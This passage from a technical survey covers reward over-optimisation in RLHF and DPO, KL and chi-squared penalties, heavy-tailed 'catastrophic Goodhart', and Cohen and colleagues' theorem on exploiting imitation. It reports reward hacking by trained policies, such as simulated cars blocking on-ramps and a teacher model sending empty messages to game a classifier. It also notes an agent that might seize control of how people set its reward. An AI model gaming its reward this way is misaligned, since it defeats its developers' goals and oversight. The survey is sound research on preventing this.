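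Lambert states the opposite as a general rule in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025): a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, though training may take more steps to get there. The best experimental evidence on that side comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the reward model's training data and to judge the results. They stopped every run early, according to its win rate during training. The final win rates against a set of reference answers were:

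| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If quality depended on KL alone, an unpenalised run stopped at the right moment would have done as well as a penalised one. The unpenalised runs did clearly worse at all three sizes, but the comparison isn't perfect. The group tuned an extra setting, β, for the penalised runs, and a policy that moves fast can pass its peak between two checkpoints. They also didn't compare the two kinds of run at equal KL, which is what the original claim was about.

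A second experiment, by Ackermann and colleagues, did plot quality against KL. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. In theory, these resets only weaken the penalty. If each phase between resets reaches its optimum, it multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(reward/β), up to a constant, so k phases multiply them by exp(k · reward/β). A single run with a penalty coefficient of β/k has the same optimum.

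A run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without them at β = 0.06 had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. For the 1-billion-parameter model, resets gave a higher gold score at a given KL from the initial model than any fixed β the group tried. The model's win rate rose from 62% with a well-tuned fixed penalty to 78% with resets. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference has the same sequence of theoretical optima, but it achieved only part of the improvement.

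This result is evidence against the idea that KL determines the gold score. Two policies at the same distance from the initial model differed in quality because they had reached that distance by different routes. The result doesn't show that an ordinary penalty beats early stopping at equal KL, since resets are a different procedure. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Ackermann and colleagues updated the policy only once per batch of samples, so PPO's clipping, which normally restrains the policy, had no effect. Their unpenalised runs may therefore have been less restrained than the earlier ones. Neither group tested this explanation, and their models and tasks also differed.

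The early-stopping result is therefore best read as a finding about one PPO set-up, but it still shows that a penalty does not always improve the trade-off between KL and true reward.

### The same hump without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation can also occur in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the exponential tilt in reverse. If the policy were the tilt for some reward, that reward would be β · ln[p(y)/q(y)] plus a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy so that this implied reward is higher for the preferred answer in each pair than for the rejected one.

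In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates rose with KL and then fell for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as KL continued to rise.

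The smallest model over-optimised almost at once and reached much higher KL at the same settings. IPO over-optimised less than DPO, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two implied rewards, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well when win rate replaced the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a parabola in KL. But a parabola in d, the shape found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. These data therefore confirm that win rate rises and then falls as KL grows, but they don't determine the exact formula.

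The cause may differ from that in ordinary RLHF. DPO's training loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, which leaves out almost all possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers and two contradictory judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. If the reference model assigns these two answers equal probability, any policy that does the same minimises the loss. It could give each of them 50%, or give each 1% and the third answer, which nobody has judged, 98%. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods did shift substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Unlike the penalty in RLHF, DPO's β doesn't act on samples from the current policy, so nothing in the loss directly opposes this drift.

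A weaker constraint can also work better if training has not yet reached the peak. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with an online version of DPO, in which a small language model judges fresh pairs of stories from the current policy. A larger judge, trained on readers' votes, served as the gold standard. As they lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on a chess-style Elo scale, with the smallest value giving the best result. The whole sweep seems to lie in the range where true reward still rises with KL. They caution that their KL records were smoothed and don't establish a safe threshold.

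Their gold ratings also show that a learned standard can miss repetition. In one of their main runs, at β = 0.02, 94% of the stories from the top-rated checkpoint began with the same line. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was also a poor guide to how well it worked in training. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the test set than judges that answered directly, but produced policies with a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss are equally robust to optimisation. The newer result suggests that this doesn't hold across different types of judge.

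### How preference data moves the peak

A better reward model postpones the decline, and training on more comparisons is one way to get one. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but repeating the same 2,000 four times didn't. Beyond that threshold, more data gave higher gold scores, but the constants α and γ followed no simple formula.

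They also used their fitted curve to forecast the effect of collecting fresh comparisons during training. Suppose a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is γ · d · ln k higher than with a single stage. The gain from each extra stage shrinks quickly, from 0.69 · γd for the second to 0.41 · γd for the third and 0.29 · γd for the fourth.

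In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran repeated rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion, collecting 1,000 comparisons per round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and turned negative. In the most successful variant, they retrained the reward model each round on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the initial model. By the fourth round, the gold score was higher at a given KL and stayed positive even at high KL, though some over-optimisation remained and most of the improvement had come by the third round. This broadly agrees with the forecast but isn't a strict test of it, because the KL distances don't accumulate across rounds when the policy restarts. Policies that instead continued from an over-optimised predecessor mostly failed to recover.

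In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the ceiling on true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

To test the part about data, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, increasing the number of prompts while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n achieved at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in this peak, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The fit was similar when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, and slightly worse for larger proxies, at 97% for the largest. With noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold ranking,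 the variance explained fell to about 95%.

These experiments are strong evidence that returns to data diminish very fast, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variance, which was not significantly different from the square root's fit. When the labels were noisy, the line fit marginally better. The square root fit clearly better only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

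The theory's independence assumption also fails here. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so the theory, read literally, predicts no gain on them. The actual gain came from the reward model's ability to generalise to new prompts.

The theory implies that the KL budget K should grow in step with ln(aM), where M is the number of comparisons and a is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget gives up available improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For 300,000 comparisons, the rule gives 12.6 nats if every answer is relevant to every prompt and 5.7 nats if only one in a thousand is. Nobody knows a for a real reward model. The proof that the gain is achievable also covers budgets only up to ln(a · √(2M)), which is 6.7 nats if every answer is relevant. The experiments don't narrow this down, because the fits concern the height of the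 peak rather than the KL at which it occurs.

For best-of-n, the rule gives a number of draws, because a KL of ln(aM) corresponds to n of about 2.7 · aM. A budget of 5.7 nats means picking the best of about 800 answers. The rule doesn't give a usable limit for reinforcement learning. With the 1,000 comparisons that Wolf and colleagues used in their first round, it allows at most 6.9 nats, but their policy's gold score didn't collapse until about 200 nats. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, so a developer who uses reinforcement learning would still have to find the peak in true quality by measuring it at several values of KL.

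## Can a policy earn a very high proxy reward at almost no KL cost?

It can if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this result and tested whether real reward models have heavy tails.

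Their first theorem covers every heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. However high the target for average reward and however small the KL budget, some policy reaches the target within the budget. Their second theorem shows that if the reward is light-tailed, limiting KL also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as KL does.

### How the construction works

We can choose a high threshold t and a number c, then multiply the probability of every output that scores above t by the same factor, so that these outputs have total probability c/t. We scale down the probabilities of all other outputs so that the total remains 1. Since the outputs in the first group each score more than t, they contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average reward.

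If the group's original probability was q, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln[(c/t)/q]. As t rises, q falls and the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero. With a light tail, ln(1/q) grows at least as fast as t, so the divergence does not fall towards zero.

Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², and let c be 10. At t = 1,000, the construction raises the share of outputs with a reward above t from one in a million to 1%. The average reward rises by at least about 10, and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. The last column gives the KL divergence for the same change in probability when the reward has an exponential tail, so that the chance of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ.

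| Threshold t | Probability before (1/t²) | Probability after (10/t) | KL with the 1/t² tail | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

The gain does not have to be 10. With c = 1,000 and t = 100 million, the policy gains 1,000 in proxy reward with a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats.

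A larger penalty coefficient doesn't help with the heavy tail either, because the penalised objective has no upper limit at any β. The constant Z in the exponential tilt is infinite, so the optimal policy of the earlier sections doesn't exist. With the exponential tail, by contrast, one nat of KL adds about one point of reward, so the penalty exceeds the gain for any β above 1.

The true reward barely moves, because the policy is still almost identical to the reference model. If the true reward has Gaussian-like tails of scale σ, its average can change by at most 0.4σ at t = 1,000 and 0.02σ at t = 1,000,000. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They call it catastrophic because optimisation brings no benefit, though most outputs are as good as before. The average harm could still be very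 large if the harm done by outputs is heavy-tailed, since the same arithmetic then applies to it.

A third theorem extends the result to language models. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. A model with suitable token probabilities can therefore produce any reweighted distribution over whole answers, and the KL divergence is the same.

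The same problem can arise without a KL penalty. Suppose a developer discards every output whose proxy reward is below some threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining outputs returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score almost always comes from a huge error on an otherwise ordinary output.

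### Light tails alone are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. This is because the exponential tilt, exp(proxy/β), is exp(true/β) times exp(error/β). Since the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward, which shifts upwards as if the proxy had no error.

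Independence matters a great deal here, and it probably fails in practice. The paper gives an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. Within that band the proxy has a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and no tail is heavy. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from the band, because only there can a large error lift an output. However strongly one selects on the proxy, the average true reward approaches 1 and goes no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but outputs near the top of the band need the smallest error to reach a high score, so they come to dominate.)

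If the noisy band lay between −2 and −1 instead, selection would drive the true reward down to −1, which is worse than not optimising. Errors can therefore cause over-optimisation without being heavy-tailed, if they vary most among poor outputs. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence between error and true reward explains the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured, but they allow that the reward models in that study may have had heavy-tailed errors.

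### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. This is the better test because the theorems concern rewards under the reference model. Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

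Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Catastrophic Goodhart is the reverse, a very large gain in reward at almost no KL. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so the researchers can't rule out one that earns more reward for less KL.

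*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that this study did not fit the generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for extreme values, or check how much its conclusion depends on where the tail is taken to begin. The distribution's shape parameter is positive for heavy tails and equals 0.5 for the 1/t² tail. The standard error of its estimate is about one plus the shape, divided by the square root of the number of values in the tail. If the tail is the top 1% of 16,000 texts, it contains 160 values, and the standard error is about 0.08. A sample of that size would reveal a 1/t² tail, but it could easily miss a 1/t¹⁰ tail, which has a shape of only 0.1 and to which the theorem also applies.

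Later papers mostly agree that the tails look light, though few set out to measure this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that common open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to make rewards heavy-tailed artificially for one experiment. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) treats reward scores as normally distributed and reports evidence that this is reasonable. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt, but its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the index describes how scores cluster near 1 and provides no evidence about unbounded errors.

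A language model with a finite context cannot, strictly speaking, have heavy-tailed rewards, because it can write only finitely many texts and one of them has the highest score. The construction can still work if the scores go high enough. If no reward exceeds 20, the favoured group would have to make up at least half of all outputs to contribute 10 to the average. Clipping the reward guarantees a ceiling, but it can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

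Even if the reward has a heavy tail, training may not find a policy with very high proxy reward and almost no KL. Many other kinds of policy also score highly, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing under a fixed β. Reinforcement learning can also reinforce only the outputs it samples. A million sampled answers might include a one-in-a-million exploit once, but would almost certainly not include a one-in-a-trillion exploit. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training with a KL cap or target, where making a rare hack more extreme adds reward without adding KL.

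### Coverage: when does accuracy carry over to the policy?

The usual tests measure a reward model's average error near the reference model, but developers need to know how large the error can become on the policy's outputs. Write e(y) for the error on output y, and as before p for the policy and q for the reference model. The policy's average absolute error is

Σ p(y) · |e(y)| = Σ [√q(y) · |e(y)|] · [p(y)/√q(y)]

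The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Hence

Σ p(y) · |e(y)| ≤ √(Σ q(y) · e(y)²) · √(Σ p(y)²/q(y))

The first factor is the root-mean-square error under the reference model; call it ε. The sum in the second factor is the average of p/q over the policy's own outputs, known as the *coverage coefficient*. It equals 1 + χ², where χ² = Σ (p(y) − q(y))²/q(y) is the *chi-squared divergence*. The result is

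average error under the policy ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²)

In the three-answer example from the first section, the policy that pads 60% of its answers has a coverage coefficient of 3.78, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 under the reference model means an average error of at most 0.19 under the policy.

KL averages the logarithm of p/q over the same outputs, which shrinks large ratios. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 1% adds 0.08 nats of KL, but gives a coverage coefficient of about 101, which allows the average error to reach ten times ε. The error reaches this limit if the proxy is wrong only about this output. If it is wrong by an amount E, then ε is E/1,000 and the policy's average error is E/100.

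No bound of this kind holds for KL without an assumption about the tails of the error distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, for which ε is finite (about 1.7), and c = 10 in the construction. At t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. At t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises to 100 million. The average error is at least 10 in both cases.

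Chi-squared also has a tail condition, since ε must be finite. The earlier 1/t² tail narrowly fails it. The construction has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 at every threshold, and combining many thresholds can make the average error arbitrarily large within a fixed limit on chi-squared. Stricter divergences can handle heavier tails. Zhang and colleagues study the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. The Rényi divergence approaches KL as the order falls to 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at order 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as the order grows. They prove that any order above 1 bounds the average reward for a class of heavy tails that decay like exp(−t^θ), with θ between 0 and 1. The bound includes a constant that remains even at zero divergence, so it rules out unlimited reward inflation but not moderate inflation. The class excludes power-law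 tails such as 1/t².

### A chi-squared penalty for preference training

Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared one makes an output's probability ratio under the optimal policy grow linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a mixture of the two penalties, which caps the ratio at 1 + R/β when rewards lie between 0 and R. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 11, compared with up to 22,000 for KL alone. A one-in-a-million exploit could then make up at most 0.001% of outputs, instead of up to about 2% under KL alone.

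The mixed penalty is much less effective against exploits that are already common. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy still pads 72% of its answers under the mixed penalty, compared with over 99.9% under the KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues build the mixed penalty into DPO and call the result χPO. χPO replaces DPO's implied reward, β · ln(p/q), with β · [p/q + ln(p/q)], and clips the difference in this reward between the two answers in a pair. They prove that χPO's shortfall against any rival policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the rival's own coverage coefficient, so the policy is nearly as good as any rival that the data cover well. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

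In one of their examples, a plain answer makes up half of the reference model's output, two exotic answers make up 0.05% each, and filler makes up the rest. The plain answer has a true reward of 0.5, one exotic answer has a true reward of 1, and everything else has a true reward of 0. In 1,000 comparisons there is about a 14% chance that neither exotic answer appears, in which case the data can't identify the good one. Suppose the fitted reward is then higher for the worthless one. At β = 0.072, the KL-penalised optimum gives that answer half the time, for an average true reward of 0.25. With the mixed penalty and the same β, the policy gives the plain answer 99% of the time and averages 0.49. A larger β would largely fix the problem with KL in this case (at 0.15 the policy gives the plain answer 94% of the time), but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no β works for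 DPO.

They compared the methods by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the win rate against a baseline, and the table gives averages over three runs:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
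| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was far more robust to a weak penalty and to long training. At the best setting for each, however, the difference was 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. The comparison at equal β also favours χPO, whose penalty contains DPO's KL term and adds another to it. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is easier to tune, and doesn't show that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO run.

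### What the stricter penalty costs

A chi-squared penalty penalises a rare good answer as heavily as an equally rare exploit. Suppose the best answer to some prompt has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model. A policy that always gave it would have a KL of 13.8 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of almost a million. A penalty strict enough to block rare hacks can therefore also prevent the policy from learning anything the reference model rarely does.

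The guarantee is also weak at the KL values developers use. The coverage coefficient is always at least exp(KL), because the average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm. At 10 nats, which was one of Ziegler's targets, the coefficient is at least 22,000. The inequality then allows the average error to be 148 times ε, so it is useful only when the reward model is extremely accurate.

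The χPO theorem also has a constant that grows as exp(2R), which Huang and colleagues attribute to the standard model of how people choose between answers. The best β depends on the coverage of the policy one hopes to match, which nobody knows in advance. If the coverage is unknown, the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to C instead of √C.

### Penalising where the policy goes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply the coverage argument to agents that act over many steps. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it is positively correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. If the correlation is ρ, and σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, they prove that

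true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

The proof again uses Cauchy-Schwarz. If both rewards are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has variance 1 − ρ², and χ² limits how far a policy can raise the average of that part. When ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation, the most that χ² allows, must raise the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. If it raises the proxy by only 0.6 standard deviations, the lower bound on the true reward's gain is zero. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any ρ below 1 there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero.

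The divergence in this theorem compares *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy visits each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares the actions chosen in a given situation, but small differences in action can add up to large differences in where an agent ends up. Suppose the reference policy makes an irreversible mistake with probability 0.1% per step and the trained policy with probability 0.2%. The KL per step is only 0.0004 nats, but after 1,000 steps the chance of having made the mistake is 86% instead of 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average per-step difference in actions, whether measured by KL, chi-squared or any related divergence, can guarantee against reward hacking in every environment.

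They tested the penalties in five environments with known hacks. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that traffic already on it could move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better, with the best coefficient for each penalty:

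| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
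| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. Switching from actions to occupancy mattered most for insulin dosing, where action penalties brought no improvement over the reference policy. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato-watering game. For the language model, the gap between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent. Choosing the best coefficient required knowing the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

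In ordinary RLHF, the model receives a prompt and writes one answer, so the KL between occupancy measures equals the usual KL between answers. The two differ when a model uses tools or holds a conversation, because its outputs affect its later inputs.

Occupancy penalties are also harder to compute, because how often a policy reaches a situation has to be estimated, while its action probabilities are available directly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish situations the policy reaches from those the reference policy reaches, and used its output as an estimate of the log probability ratio. The chi-squared penalty uses the exponential of that output, so an error of 1 in the output makes the penalty wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

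Another response to poor coverage is to collect judgements on the behaviour the policy produces. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward and repeatedly gather preferences between the behaviour it produces and that of a reference policy. They use these preferences to learn a correction to the reward, which mainly lowers the score of steps that were scored too highly under the original. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The reference policy is used only in these comparisons, so the trained policy can move far from it.

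## Does closeness to the reference model mean closeness to trusted behaviour?

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, but the reference model usually only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a strong reward maximiser can exploit flaws in the imitation while staying close to the reference model. In the paper, "trusted" means only that the people are certain to avoid the particular bad outcomes that worry the developer.

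### Small divergences do not add up

A policy can be close to the reference model, and the reference model close to trusted behaviour, while the policy is far from trusted behaviour. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, as Cohen and colleagues show with coins. Suppose a trusted person's coin never lands heads, while the reference model's coin and the policy's coin each land heads 1% of the time. The KL from the person to the reference model is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, and the KL from the policy to the reference model is zero. But the KL from the policy to the person is infinite, because the policy gives heads a positive probability and the person gives it zero.

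A policy can stay close to the reference model without staying close to trusted behaviour because of the order of the distributions in the imitation objective. Training a model to imitate people minimises KL(people ‖ model), which averages over what people write. It therefore heavily penalises a model that misses something people write, but hardly penalises one that gives a little probability to something they would never write. Reward training can then amplify that probability. A policy that raises the probability of such an output from 1% to 50% can have a KL of only 1.6 nats from the reference model.

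### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for exploits

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the next action. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The imitator observes trusted people, reweights the programs by how well they predicted those people's actions, and uses the weighted mixture to predict what the people would do next.

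A policy then maximises a reward under a limit on its total KL from this imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that whenever an event occurs for the first time, some policy can earn almost the maximum reward from then on while its KL stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the reward, detect the event and compute a number related to the reward target, but not on how long the policy runs or how safely the people behaved. The reward in the theorem lies between 0 and 1, so the result does not depend on heavy-tailed errors.

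The proof pairs every program in the mixture with a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on it searches for a policy with nearly maximal reward and follows it. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Because the event has never happened before, the original and the copy have predicted all the data equally well, so the data cannot have changed the ratio of their weights. When the event occurs, the copies therefore hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the mixture. The reward-maximising policy can make no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so its KL is at most Δ · ln 2 nats. (The paper's formula divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is also true.)

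Suppose the extra instructions take 500 bits. The total KL is then at most 347 nats, however long the policy runs. That is a lot for a single answer but little for an agent that runs for a long time. Ziegler's group allowed 0.42 nats per token in one task, and at that rate the allowance would reach 347 nats after about 830 tokens.

The policy can also imitate people until a suitable unprecedented event occurs, and use its KL budget only then. Collecting more data from trusted people makes the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, but only very slowly. For example, the billionth time step is unprecedented, and "a billion" takes few bits to specify. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions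 despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward is itself a bad sign. In the paper's example, an agent in the real world could secure such reward permanently only by taking control of how people set it.

Some other measures of distance would do worse than KL. Under a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, the best policy raises the probability of only reward-maximising actions, even if the reference model perfectly copies trusted people. A KL limit at least rules out anything the reference model never does.

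### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in a real language model. Their policy plays a teacher chatting with a student. The base model of Mixtral 8x7B, trained only to predict text, writes the student's lines and is also the reference model for the teacher. A small classifier scores how positive each student reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and that score is the teacher's reward. An episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

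The team first tried a fixed penalty per token but could not find a coefficient that worked. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a coefficient large enough to prevent this also kept the policy from learning anything. The team therefore gave the policy a hard KL budget for the whole episode. At every token, the policy chooses what fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the software blends the policy's preferred distribution with the reference model's to match that amount.

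With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student replied with silence. The classifier treats an empty reply as neutral and scores it 0.5. Empty turns are also short, so many fit into an episode, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it could not make the student stay silent every time, but it used almost the whole budget trying to.

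GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy with the larger budget, counting the base model as having a budget of zero:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

If a policy always shows a behaviour and stays within a KL budget of 10 nats, the behaviour must have a probability of at least 1 in 22,000 under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student. If they are right, the policy is further from real people than from Mixtral, the reference model.

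That estimate is plausible, but nobody measured it. The earlier rare-event calculation showed that 10 nats would leave room for reward hacking even if the reference model imitated people perfectly. So the experiment shows that a KL budget can fail to stop a policy from collapsing into a simple, useless routine, but not how much of the failure came from Mixtral's errors in imitating people.

### Does the theorem apply to real language models?

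Language models, like Solomonoff induction, learn by predicting the next token as well as they can, although nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian reasoner. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. They regard Solomonoff induction as extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so they take its failure as a warning about models that come closer to that ideal.

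The experiment supports part of the argument. A reward maximiser found a simple behaviour, silence, that the imitator had not ruled out and that required only a small KL divergence. But the proof relies on reward maximisation being simple to describe, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The paper acknowledges that this step remains untested.

The theorem also proves only that a suitable policy exists. As with heavy-tailed rewards, training may not find it, especially if the policy must imitate people until a rare event and only then start to optimise. The theorem's numbers can't be applied directly to a real network either, because the network may give such a switch much more or much less probability than 2^(−Δ). A more mundane reason to distrust the reference for current models is that a base model learns from text by all sorts of people, so it may have learned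 bad behaviour directly from examples.

### Why total KL matters more than KL per token

The silent teacher used much of its KL budget on the first few empty messages, which were unlikely under Mixtral. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence.

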